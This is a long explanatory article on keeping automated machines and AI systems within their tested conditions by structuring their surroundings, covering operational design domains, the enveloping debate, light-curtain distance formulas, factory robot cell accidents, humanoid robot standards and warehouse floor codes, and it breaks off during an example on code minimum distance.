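# Structuring operating environments to keep AI systems within tested conditions

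## Why testing covers only some conditions, and how surroundings can be kept within them

Structuring an operating environment means changing or policing the place where an automated machine works, so that the machine meets only conditions people have already tested it in. The environment includes the people, objects, weather and rules in that place. A household dishwasher cleans plates reliably, even though it cannot recognise a plate or find one in a sink, because it is a closed, waterproof box with racks in fixed positions, and a person loads it and shuts the door. In *AI and the path to envelopment*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) pictured the alternative, a humanoid robot that washes dishes by hand. Such a robot might scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate, and nobody could list in advance all the other mistakes it could make.

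Car manufacturers build artificial surroundings in which their robots succeed, rather than sending robots out into the world to build cars, as the philosopher Luciano Floridi pointed out in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016). Fences around factory robots, codes on warehouse floors and the mapped areas to which robotaxi companies confine their cars all structure a machine's surroundings in this way.

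### Tested conditions and the operational design domain

A system's tested conditions are the range of situations in which people have measured its behaviour before use, and they never include every situation that could arise. Richard Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for carmakers from the University of York, traces the limits to perception and action. A camera may work badly when bright sunlight strikes it at a low angle, and a car needs much more road to stop on ice. In an ordinary car, a human driver deals with whatever the engineers failed to foresee. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, point out that an autonomous system may have no human to do this, so its designers have to understand the hazards beforehand. They add that describing a complex, open setting completely may be intractable.

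The operational design domain (ODD) is the written statement of the conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from the car industry. The standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, includes restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. The ODD records the conditions the designers declared, which can differ from those that the evidence shows were tested. Hawkins warns that if the designers leave an important condition out of the ODD, the people who assure the vehicle's safety may never consider it.

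Engineers also disagree about what an ODD is. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions, ranging from everything that a system can be exposed to on the road to the domain over which a vehicle can operate safely. If an ODD is defined by safe operation, a crash caused by the vehicle would only mean that it had been outside its ODD, and no ODD could ever be found unsafe.

Even with an agreed definition, operating conditions can be hard to specify. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that engineers can often state the range of a single quantity easily, but that the relations between quantities are sometimes almost impossible to write down in advance. For instance, the safe landing speed of an aircraft depends on the weather. Suppose a team tests a vehicle at high speed on dry roads and at low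 speed on wet ones. An ODD that lists "wet or dry" and "low to high speed" separately would also allow high speed on a wet road, which the team has not tested.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on June 24, 2026. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules require manufacturers to support their safety case, the documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with simulation, track tests and real-world trials across the ODD. An official of the forum expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

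Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained and tested on and those it encounters in use, and it can occur without any fault in the machine. Robbins describes software for detecting skin cancer that developers trained mostly on images of fair-skinned patients, and which does worse on darker skin. The developers could have found that gap by counting the images, but often nobody knows which features of its surroundings a machine relies on, or how. The roboticist Ian Horswill observed in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* that this can happen once designers have specialised a machine to its surroundings. For example, a robot that steers by the contrast between a pale floor and dark skirting boards will stop steering correctly if somebody paints the boards to match the floor.

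### Improving the machine, restricting its use or changing the place

Engineers have the same three options that the cognitive scientist David Kirsh listed for creatures in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*. A creature can do better in the world by adapting to its environment, moving to another, or changing the environment itself.

Developers can widen the tested conditions by improving the machine with better sensors, more training data and more tests, but design involves trade-offs. Kirsh remarks that a body built for speed on flat ground is unlikely to be agile on rocks as well.

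Operators can restrict a system's use. Kirsh calls the animal version of this strategy "Just Say No". A beaver that passes over a difficult stream for an easier one improves its average and worst results without getting better at building dams. Limiting a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) to daylight and dry roads has the same effect, but the vehicle then makes fewer journeys.

People can also change the environment. A creature that clears a path across rocky ground can cross it more easily with the same legs. Robbins describes the equivalent for cars: transmitters in the road that signal an approaching stop sign, so that a car can detect it even when mud or thick fog hides it. This approach requires little of the machine, but whoever controls the site needs the authority to alter it and the patience to maintain the changes. A change that helps with one task can also do damage elsewhere.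 In Kirsh's example, a chimpanzee that leaves a good nutcracking stone where others will find it may also show predators where to wait.

### Markers, barriers, cleared ground and access rules

One of the four tools for structuring an environment is the marker, an object or pattern that people place so that a machine can locate itself or recognise something reliably. Examples include floor codes, buried magnets and painted lines. Markers mainly help with perception, by replacing a hard recognition problem with an easy one. In *Infrastructure to support robots*, Grace McFassel and Dylan Shell simulated warehouse robots whose poor cameras misjudged the size of parked trucks, so the best policy was to avoid the gaps between trucks and take a longer route. When the simulated manager outlined the parking spots with high-visibility tape, the best policy was to drive between the trucks, even though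 the robots had the same cameras.

Barriers such as fences, walls and berms keep people or objects out of a machine's area. A light curtain is a barrier made of a row of beams, and it stops the machine when anything breaks a beam. Barriers simplify control. A robot behind a fence does not have to predict what a passer-by will do, and a wrong movement hits nobody. Robbins gives the extreme example of a machine that can fire bullets, which he argues might be acceptable if it fires only on a user's command and stands in a bulletproof room.

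Clearing ground means removing obstacles, vegetation, traffic or people from an area. This helps perception, because there are fewer objects to tell apart and fewer things to hide them, and it helps control by leaving room to brake or swerve.

An access rule sets who and what may enter the machine's area, and how. It also makes the behaviour of those who enter more predictable, as long as they obey it. Such rules are most useful where no sensor can do the job. For example, Philip Agre and Ian Horswill (1997), in *Lifeworld Analysis*, asked how hospitals prevent infection when nobody can see whether a surface is sterile. Hospitals keep operating theatres cleaner than corridors, make staff wash and wear gloves, and treat a wrapped tongue depressor as clean and one in the bin as dirty, rather than searching for contaminated objects one by one. They disinfect everything at intervals whether it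 needs it or not, and staff would keep washing their hands even if the hospital briefly had no patients.

In an earlier analysis, Horswill explains that a constraint on the environment lets a designer replace a mechanism with a more efficient one that behaves the same way. For example, a robot on a floor that is guaranteed to be flat needs no sensor for holes. But the two mechanisms are equivalent only while the constraint holds. If somebody lifts a floor panel, the robot without the sensor can't detect the hole.

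### The arithmetic of exposure

How much a change of surroundings can achieve depends on how often a machine leaves its tested conditions and how badly it performs there:

failure rate = (share of time inside tested conditions × rate inside) + (share of time outside × rate outside)

A machine that has run for 10,000 test hours without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 hours is e to the power −10,000r, which drops to 5% when r is about 3 in 10,000. Any higher rate would probably have produced a failure during the test, so 3 in 10,000 per hour is the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of failure-free hours gives this bound, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

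Testing doesn't measure how often the system fails outside the tested conditions. Suppose it fails there once per 100 hours. That rate and the shares of time in the table are invented.

| Situation | Rate inside, per 10,000 hours | Rate outside, per 10,000 hours | Share of time outside | Total, per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 100 | 10% | 12.7 |
| Ten times as many failure-free test hours | 0.3 | 100 | 10% | 10.3 |
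| Machine twice as good outside | 3 | 50 | 10% | 7.7 |
| Surroundings structured | 3 | 100 | 0.5% | 3.5 |
| Surroundings structured, and ten times the test hours | 0.3 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.8 |

Initially, the 10% of time the machine spends outside tested conditions accounts for almost four-fifths of its failures. Another 90,000 hours of testing under the old conditions barely changes the total. Structuring the surroundings to reduce the share of time outside those conditions from 10% to 0.5% cuts the total from 12.7 to 3.5. To get the same result by improving the machine alone, engineers would have to make it nearly thirteen times as reliable in conditions they have not tested. Once the share of time outside drops below about 3%, uncertainty about the tested conditions contributes more to the total than the time spent outside them, and extra test hours become worthwhile.

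These estimates assume that the test hours resemble use. Ten thousand hours on an empty night shift are poor evidence about a crowded afternoon, and hours logged before the markers were installed don't test the place with markers in it. If dirt or wear makes the markers unreadable for an extra 2% of the time, and the machine is then outside its tested conditions, the total rises from 3.5 to 5.4 failures per 10,000 hours. Relying on the markers may also raise the failure rate outside tested conditions because, as Horswill's analysis suggests, designers have removed what the machine no longer needed. If that rate were 1 in 10, the structured place would have about 8 failures per 10,000 hours, more than the unstructured place would have with a machine that fails half as often outside its tested conditions. The formula also counts all failures equally, so a dented shelf adds as much to the total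 as a death.

### Enveloping, and who adapts to whom

Floridi gave structuring its best-known philosophical treatment under the name "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) argued that people had been enveloping the world for decades without fully realising it. Envelopes used to come with the machine, as with a dishwasher, or stay inside a factory, but he wrote that they were now spreading everywhere. He argued that driverless vehicles were having less trouble getting about because their surroundings had come to suit machines of limited ability, not because of a breakthrough in machine intelligence.

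This account fits factories well, but it is now too strong for cars. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to figures in The Korea Herald, and they drive on streets laid out for human drivers. Better maps and careful choice of cities help, but much of the gain came from improvements in the vehicles themselves.

Floridi's worry has held up better than his explanation. He wrote that technologies might shape the physical world and people's ideas so thoroughly that people have to adjust to the machines because nothing else works. In the abstract of a later talk, *Enveloping the World*, he raised the same issue, asking whether these technologies will empower people or constrain them. Robbins gives concrete examples, such as spending on machine-readable roads that might leave drivers of older cars on crumbling ones. If machines came to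 rely on sensors implanted in people, they would not detect anyone who refused an implant. Robbins concludes that an envelope can itself be unethical, and that the public should learn what envelope a machine requires before the machine arrives, while people can still refuse.

Floridi's answer was to use better foresight to reject the worst distortions and tolerate others where they matter little or are temporary. That leaves open who decides which distortions to accept. In a factory, the firm that profits from the robot also pays for the fence and trains the staff to respect it, but on a public street, much of the adjusting would fall to pedestrians and cyclists who didn't buy the system.

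### What one must know before enclosing a machine

Floridi used enveloping to explain when machines succeed. Robbins turned it into a test of when people may use them. His starting point was the complaint that nobody can follow the reasoning of modern machine-learning systems. He answered that an opaque system can be acceptable if its surroundings constrain it properly, and that this requires five pieces of knowledge:

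- the training data, and whom or what they leave out;
- the inputs, meaning the combined readings of all the sensors;
- the function, or what the machine is for;
- the outputs, meaning everything it is able to do;
- the boundaries, which settle the situations it can encounter.

The items affect one another. A robot vacuum cleaner's boundary is one floor of a home, which its owner can check for hazards. A robot that guides blind people outdoors has no such boundary, and nobody can survey its inputs. Unlimited inputs are harmless if the outputs are harmless. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, can only produce a legal move, whatever its input. Driverless cars worry Robbins because they combine endlessly novel inputs with outputs that can kill.

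From this he concludes that using a machine is unethical if its envelope is too difficult or too expensive to build, and in 2019 he placed autonomous cars in that class. He attributes to Elon Musk the objection that holding back such cars leads to deaths. His answer, that enclosed machines leave plenty of room for innovation, doesn't address those deaths. A car with an imperfect envelope may still have a lower total failure rate than the human driver it replaces, in which case refusing to use it also harms people. The United Nations rules make this comparison with human drivers. Mondaq reports that a system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

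Robbins also concedes that his requirements would rule out a general-purpose AI, which accepts any input and performs many tasks. He thought this mattered little because he did not expect such a system soon. General-purpose models are now in everyday use, so the exclusion matters more. His five questions are still a good checklist for a machine that does one task in one place.

### Keeping a place in order, and what it costs

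A structured place needs upkeep, because paint wears off and people leave boxes in the aisle. A line of AI research from the 1990s treated this upkeep as part of intelligent behaviour. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, started from the common assumption that an agent learns by finding regularities in the world, and added that an agent that stays in one place for long can also create and maintain them. Hammond, Converse and Grass developed the idea in *The stabilization of environments* (1995). Agre and Horswill explain it through household habits such as restocking the pantry and putting things back where they belong. People do these chores with no particular meal in mind, and later find the hammer or the cornflakes where they expect them. A robot that returns every tool to its slot likewise keeps its later tasks within conditions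 that its designers have tested.

Engineers can calculate whether a change to a robot's surroundings is worth making. McFassel and Shell treat infrastructure as a design choice alongside motors and sensors. They describe each robot's work as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability and cost of each outcome. A new floor or marking alters the probabilities and costs. The analyst works out the expected cost of a trip before and after the change, multiplies by the number of robots and trips, and adds the price of construction. The investment breaks even when the savings equal that price.

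McFassel and Shell use the example of a care home where robots deliver medicine along carpeted corridors. Smooth plastic runners along the edges of the corridors let the robots move faster and more accurately. In the simulation, an average trip took 157.9 seconds on carpet. With runners, it took 132.3 seconds for robots that kept their old routes and crossed the runners by chance, and 100.7 seconds for robots that planned new routes to use them. Replacing the runners every year would cost $1,500. At 48 trips a day, with the time saved valued at a nursing assistant's wage of $16 an hour, the home would recover that cost in 123 days. McFassel and Shell gave up some efficiency by keeping the runners away from doorways to carpeted rooms, where residents might trip.

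Not every change helps. In another simulation, speed bumps on a road raised the average robot journey from 242.8 to 252.6 seconds. A footbridge through the neighbouring park cut it to 148.3 seconds, but only for robots whose planners knew that the bridge existed. In a simulated hotel, a radio-style beacon would have saved delivery robots only about 26 seconds per hour of work compared with a compass. These models mostly measure time. A safety case would also need an estimate of the harm from rare accidents, which is the hardest figure to obtain.

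### Detecting the edge and stopping

Osborne and Hawkins argue that an autonomous system will inevitably, at some point, move outside the conditions its designers described. Hawkins therefore says a vehicle's makers must show that it operates safely within the defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk.

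A safe stop is the low-risk state a system should reach when it is outside its tested conditions. Which state is low-risk depends on the place. A warehouse robot can usually cut its motors where it stands, but a car that does so in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new hazard. The car needs a hard shoulder or lay-by within reach, so making a safe stop possible may require changes to the road. A full stop is sometimes unnecessary. Osborne and Hawkins propose that designers also define a reduced domain, in which a machine with a degraded sensor or in worse weather keeps operating under tighter restrictions.

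Structured surroundings make the edge easier to detect. Agre and Horswill note that communities arrange for some dangers to announce themselves, as when gas suppliers add a strong smell to natural gas. A missing marker can serve the same purpose: a robot that should pass a floor code every metre has good reason to stop after two metres without one. Gradual changes are harder to catch. Christensen and colleagues build a detector for them out of recorded data. Each recorded condition known to lie inside the ODD gives any new condition a score between 0 and 1, which is high when the two are close and fades with distance. The detector combines the scores by the formula

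α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)).

If two recorded conditions give a new one scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rest give it zero, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The system counts as inside its ODD while the total stays above a threshold. Engineers decide how often they can tolerate a false alarm, then set the threshold using held-back data. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method shrinks the reach of nearby records until the score is low enough. Christensen and colleagues validated the method on synthetic benchmarks and one aviation case. The method misses any quantity that nobody thought to record. This is one reason for the reporting duties in the new United Nations rules, which require manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles' performance after sale (UN News, 2026).

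A detector that stops the machine when it leaves tested conditions could in principle replace structuring. Suppose the machine in the table's starting case, which is outside its tested conditions 10% of the time, had a detector that caught nine-tenths of those hours, and every stop was safe. Failures would fall from 12.7 to about 3.7 per 10,000 scheduled hours, almost as low as with structuring, but the machine would be stopped for 9% of its scheduled hours. In the structured environment, the same detector would stop it for less than 0.5% of them.

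## Fenced robot cells in factories

A robot cell is a closed-off part of a factory floor where one or more robots repeat the same task. Structuring the environment is easiest here, because a single firm owns the floor, chooses the parts and controls who comes near the machine. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a typical task at a die-casting plant. The robot took each casting out of the machine that had formed it, dipped it into a tank and put it into a press for trimming. It repeated the same 27 steps about once a minute. Testing those steps covers nearly everything the robot will do in normal operation.

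### What a cell consists of

The fence, usually steel mesh or clear plastic, keeps people out of the robot's reach. Sanderson and colleagues recommended that it enclose the robot completely, since chains, railings and painted lines only warn people. Staff have to go in to clean and make repairs, so the fence has a gate with an interlock, a switch that halts the robot when the gate opens.

A light curtain often replaces the gate where workers load parts many times an hour, because a gate would slow them down. Some machines instead have a laser scanner, which does the same job by surrounding the machine with invisible beams, according to OSHRC, the US commission that hears appeals against workplace-safety penalties.

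The fence is separate from the equipment that makes the robot's task easy. A fixture is a clamp, tray or set of pins that holds every workpiece in the same position, so the robot can repeat a recorded movement without searching for the part. If a camera guides the robot, lamps and hoods keep the lighting constant so that a part looks the same day and night.

The fence protects people from a robot that could kill them, but it doesn't affect how accurately the robot welds. The fixture holds the part in place for welding, and removing it would make the robot miss the part without putting people outside the fence at greater risk. Task failures still affect safety indirectly, because when a crooked part or dirty sensor stops the line, someone has to go through the gate to fix it.

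### How far away a light curtain must stand

A light curtain doesn't hold anyone back. It has to stand far enough from the robot that the robot stops before a person who has crossed the beams can reach it. The standard ISO 13855 gives the method for working out this distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, sets out the formula in the current edition, from November 2024:

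S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- S is the separation distance in millimetres, and must be at least 100 mm.
- K is the speed at which a person approaches: 1,600 mm/s for walking, or 2,000 mm/s for a moving arm or hand.
- T is the time in seconds from the moment the sensor reacts until the machine is safe. Engineers who measure it take the longest of ten measurements.
- DDS is a single quantity, the distance that part of a body can get through or past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts.
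- Z is an extra margin for things like measurement error and weakening brakes.

Suppose the robot takes 0.5 s to stop. A person walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm before it does. If the allowance for reaching through the beams is 200 mm and the extra margin is 50 mm (both figures are invented), the curtain must stand 1,050 mm from the nearest point the robot can reach. The calculation must first be done with the faster arm speed, which gives 1,250 mm. Because that is more than 500 mm, the standard permits using the walking speed instead, provided the result is still at least 500 mm.

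Every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 mm to the required distance. If worn brakes lengthened the stop to 0.7 s, the curtain would need to be 1,370 mm away, and its existing position at 1,050 mm would no longer be far enough.

The formula also applies only within tested conditions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) describes its approach speeds as proven in practice, but excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3,000 mm/s would cover 1,500 mm in half a second and reach the robot in the example before it stopped. Access rules that forbid running and keep children out help to make the distance valid.

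### ISO 10218 and the moving fence

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and its current edition dates from February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 2 covers robot applications and cells, from integration and commissioning through maintenance to decommissioning. ANSI, the US standards institute, notes that the standard does not apply to military, surgical or consumer robots, although their makers can borrow its principles.

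The new edition spells out much that the 2011 edition left implicit. It requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. A safety function is something the control system does to protect people, such as an emergency stop or an enforced speed limit. The standard now sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for these functions, as KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* explains. It also includes test methods for the classes, guidance on loading and unloading by hand, and cybersecurity requirements, according to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. Cybersecurity matters for physical safety because an intruder in the controller might be able to switch off a speed limit.

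The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". IDEC, an automation supplier, reports that the standard refers instead to collaborative tasks, the parts of a robot's sequence when the robot and its operators are inside the same safeguarded space. This describes the risk better, because the same light, slow arm may be harmless holding a sponge and dangerous holding a blade.

One way to share the space is speed-and-separation monitoring, which ISO 13855 calls speed and separation control. Sensors track people near the robot, and the robot slows, changes its path or stops to keep the required distance from them. The calculation needs an additional term, SM, because the robot may be moving towards the person:

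S = (K × T) + DDS + SM + Z

SM = v₀ × T − (d/2) × tₘ² + (a/2) × tᵣ²

Here v₀ is the robot's speed when the sensor reacts, d is its deceleration, tₘ is the braking time, a is any acceleration that continues before braking, and tᵣ is the control system's response time.

If a robot hand approaches at a steady 1,000 mm/s, the controls respond in 0.1 s, and the brakes take another 0.4 s, the deceleration is 2,500 mm/s². SM is 500 − 200 = 300 mm, and the required distance grows from 1,050 to 1,350 mm. At 250 mm/s, the same brakes need 0.1 s, the whole stop takes 0.2 s, and the required distance drops to about 610 mm. The robot can therefore work at full speed while everyone is more than 1.35 m away, slow down as somebody approaches, and stop if they come closer still.

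Speed-and-separation monitoring works like a fence that moves with the robot and the people, but it protects only people its sensors can detect. A worker crouching behind a pallet is unprotected unless a sensor can detect them past it, whereas a steel fence keeps people out even if no sensor has detected them. Monitoring therefore makes safety depend more on the machine and less on its surroundings than a steel fence does.

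### How cells fail

Most of the available evidence on deaths concerns people whose work had already brought them close to the robot. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots over 26 years in the national register of fatal work injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them. The records of 24 deaths (58.5%) include a reference to maintenance. Seventeen of these records include details of the work, and in 12 of those 17 cases the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

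The share of deaths that involved maintenance rose from 8 of 19 in 1992–2004 to 16 of 22 in 2005–2017. Some of that rise may come from better records, since the register allowed much longer descriptions from 2011. Layne did not calculate a death rate per robot, but deaths stayed roughly level while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000, which suggests that each robot became less dangerous.

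Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, died in June 2016 at the Alabama plant of Ajin USA, a car-parts maker. A sensor fault had stopped a machine inside a cell. She and three co-workers went in to clear the fault, and a robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, according to *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023), a statement from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator.

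The cell had a gate with an electrical interlock, and OSHRC records that the company's written rules required staff to put the robots in manual mode, open the gate and apply lockout/tagout before entering. In lockout/tagout, workers cut the power and typically padlock the switch off, each using their own lock and name tag, so nobody can turn the machine on until all of them have come out. Nobody in the cell had done this. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, in the 15 minutes before the accident workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of their supervisors, and supervisors did the same twice. The company pleaded guilty to a wilful violation, and the court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate.

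The designers of a robot cell assume that nobody is within the robot's reach while it runs at full power. The fence can't ensure this once people are inside, so their safety depends on an access rule that takes time to follow. At Ajin, where stopping the line cost money, supervisors had let the rule lapse for at least two years.

Restarts have killed people even after the safeguards stopped the robot correctly. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes an accident on December 2, 2024, in which entrance sensors stopped a robot as an 18-year-old went in to clean a sensor, and a co-worker who did not know he was there reset the machine from the control panel. In September 2026, a worker in his forties died after an accident at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea. Police believe that he and a colleague had gone under a stalled packing robot to inspect it, and that the colleague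 came out first, thought they were both clear and switched it back on, according to 서울신문's *로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026).

An interlock can detect an open gate without detecting the person who walked through it. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 includes rules on where to put start and reset buttons relative to people inside the safeguarded space. Those rules can keep a person inside from reaching a button, but a colleague outside can still press it. A personal padlock on the power switch would have prevented both restarts.

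Altering a fence can introduce defects. WorkSafe's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes a death at an Australian fertiliser factory, where a gate added after the robot was commissioned left a gap that a person could squeeze through without setting off any safety device. A worker entered the fenced area while the robot still had power and tripped a light sensor that set the arm moving. He died when the arm trapped him against steel rollers.

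In the 1984 death that Sanderson and colleagues investigated, the robot stood behind two rails with an interlocked gate, but there was a 32-inch (81 cm) gap beside the gate. Co-workers thought the operator had gone in to blow scrap metal off the floor. The rear of the robot pinned him against a steel post that the company had installed to block erratic arm movements. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, warned in its own alert about the case that workers may recognise the danger around a robot's arm but miss the danger from its other moving parts.

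Sanderson and colleagues suggested that the man's behaviour may have been the major factor, because he had been warned during training not to enter. The company still replaced the rails with a fence that closed the gaps. That was the more useful response, since a barrier that stops only people who already follow the rules adds little protection. The steel post also shows that a protective change can create a new hazard.

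### Humanoid robots in factories

Humanoid robots can in principle use tools and workplaces designed for people, which would reduce the need for fixtures, but they still needed barriers when factories began trying them out. In May 2025, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the manufacturer Agility Robotics, said that trials had to take place inside cages until the robots could safely interact with workers, according to Axios' *Why robots need fences*. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reported that Agility's robots were working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory in mid-2026. Some humanoids had begun to leave their cages by October 2026, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*.

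Part of the difficulty is that AI controls these humanoid robots and they perform several jobs. Mint contrasts them with welding and palletising robots, which follow fixed rules and produce the same result each time. Engineers can test every step of a 27-step cycle but not everything a humanoid might do.

The other difficulty is balance. If an ordinary factory arm loses power, its brakes can hold it in place, which is usually a safe stop. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and one that is 1.7 m tall could hit anyone standing within roughly that distance of its feet.

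Crouching under power before switching off would be safer, but it takes time. If a robot needed two seconds to crouch, a walking person would cover 3.2 m in that time, and the safety-distance formula adds other allowances to that. A fault in a knee joint might also make a controlled crouch impossible. Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance after such a fault and, if that fails, collapses onto itself. Dexmate avoids the problem by mounting long arms on a heavy wheeled base. Both solutions are described in Mint, based on the makers' own accounts. Mint also reports that manufacturers know of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid, but so few humanoids work near people that this record is weak evidence of safety.

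No published international standard deals with these hazards. BSI, the British standards body, has published the proposal for a new one, ISO 25785-1. The proposal explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. The new standard will cover industrial robots that must keep correcting their balance, however many legs or wheels they have.

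ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. ISO's *Robotics* shows that it had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. Publication is due around May 2028. Until then, a firm that operates a humanoid outside a fenced cell has to build much of the safety argument itself.

Kevin Reese, an Agility engineer who leads the ISO project, wants manufacturers to move in stages from enclosed work cells to shared work and then to close interaction. In ZDNet Korea's *애질리티로보틱스 "휴머노이드, 집보다 공장이 먼저"*, he argues that humanoids should start in industry, where firms can control access and train workers, and reach homes last. He also accepts that balancing robots will inevitably fall, and emphasizes making sure nobody gets hurt when they do. For now, a strong enough cage protects people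 even if the robot falls badly.

### The case for taking fences down

Fences and light curtains take up floor space. An arm with a reach of 900 mm sweeps a circle of about 2.5 square metres. A light curtain 1,050 mm beyond that circle encloses about 12 square metres, nearly five times as much. A solid fence can stand closer because nobody can walk through it, but it is awkward to move when the product changes. It also prevents a person and a robot from sharing a task, such as when the robot holds a heavy part while the worker connects its cables.

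Mantis Robotics (2026) claims to have removed the need for this trade-off. In February 2026, it announced a safety certificate for an arm that works without a fence, adjusts its speed when it detects people nearby, and takes up the same floor space as a human worker. The arm can move at up to 10 m/s. At that speed, its tip would travel a metre in a tenth of a second, which is farther than the arm's reach, so it must slow down well before a person gets close. A busy aisle beside the robot could therefore keep it well below its top speed.

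The certificate is also for Part 1 of ISO 10218, which covers the robot, so the buyer still has to assess the application under Part 2, including the tool and the workpiece. A fence can stop a part that flies out of the gripper, but a sensor that detects people cannot. ISO 13855 explicitly excludes ejected material from its distance rules.

Injury records somewhat support caution about removing fences. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims. Uncaged robots accounted for 31.2% and caged ones for 13.9%, while the descriptions of the other 54.8% did not make clear which kind was involved. These shares do not show which kind was more dangerous, because that also depends on how many of each Ohio had and how long people worked beside them. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, which Suresh and colleagues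 link to better standards and technology. Most injuries were minor, with 85% of claims involving only medical care or at most seven days off work.

Factories can adopt better sensors and still keep their fences. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injury reports to US regulators, calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual hands and other extremities. Such sensors could be most valuable inside a fenced cell, where they could block a restart while somebody is still cleaning or repairing the machine.

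## Warehouse floors marked for mobile robots

Warehouse robots travel, so their operators have to structure the whole floor, whereas a robot in a factory cell stays in one place and needs only a fence around it. Amazon has done this on the largest scale. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, a maker of low, wheeled robots that drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker at the edge of the floor. The worker takes out the item a customer ordered, and the robot carries the shelves away. Amazon now has more than a million robots, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Most of them move shelves or packages inside structured buildings, as BTW Media points out in a review of the fleet.

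Amazon calls its shelf-carrying robots drive units. The current models are Hercules and Titan, and Titan can lift twice as much as Hercules. The drive units work in an area Amazon calls a robotics field, which has square barcodes stuck to the floor.

### How a robot finds its position

*Systems and methods to facilitate human/robot interaction* (Stubbs, Verminski et al., 2017), an Amazon patent, describes a warehouse floor with codes at the corners of a grid. The grid covers almost the entire floor, including the parts under the shelves. A camera on the robot's underside photographs each code as the robot drives over it. Software converts the pattern into an identification number and looks up its location in the robot's own database or a central one. Some codes contain their own coordinates.

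The picture also shows where the robot is in relation to the code. Suppose a code lies 12 m east and 7 m north of one corner of the building, and a robot is driving due east. If the code appears 20 mm ahead of the robot's centre and 10 mm to its right, the robot's centre is 11.98 m east and 7.01 m north of that corner. The angle of the code in the picture shows the robot's heading. If the code looks turned 1° clockwise, the robot has turned 1° anticlockwise from its course, and it steers back.

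Between codes, a robot can estimate its position by counting the turns of its wheels, but small errors add up. A robot whose heading is off by 1° drifts about 17 mm sideways for every metre it drives. After 50 m it would be almost 90 cm off course and could hit a row of shelves. With a code every metre, the robot corrects the error when it is still about 17 mm.

The codes also have to be close enough together for the robot to find the next one. Suppose the camera covers 50 mm on either side of the robot's centre line. If one code is too dirty to read, the robot reaches the next with an error of 35 mm and can still photograph it, so it could safely continue. If two in a row are unreadable, the error at the third is 52 mm and the code is out of view, so the robot should stop after the second.

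When the robot reaches the place where its shelves should be, a second camera, pointing upwards, reads a label on the underside of the shelves there. This catches cases where the wrong shelves are in that spot, which the floor codes cannot reveal because they only identify the robot's position.

### How a code rejects a misread

A misread code is more dangerous than an unreadable one, because the robot then updates its position to the wrong location. Designers guard against this by using only a small fraction of the possible patterns of black and white squares. Each square is one bit, and the chosen patterns differ from one another in many bits. The smallest number of differing bits between any two patterns in the set is the set's minimum distance.

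Take a toy set of four codes with six bits each:

000000, 001111, 110011, 111100

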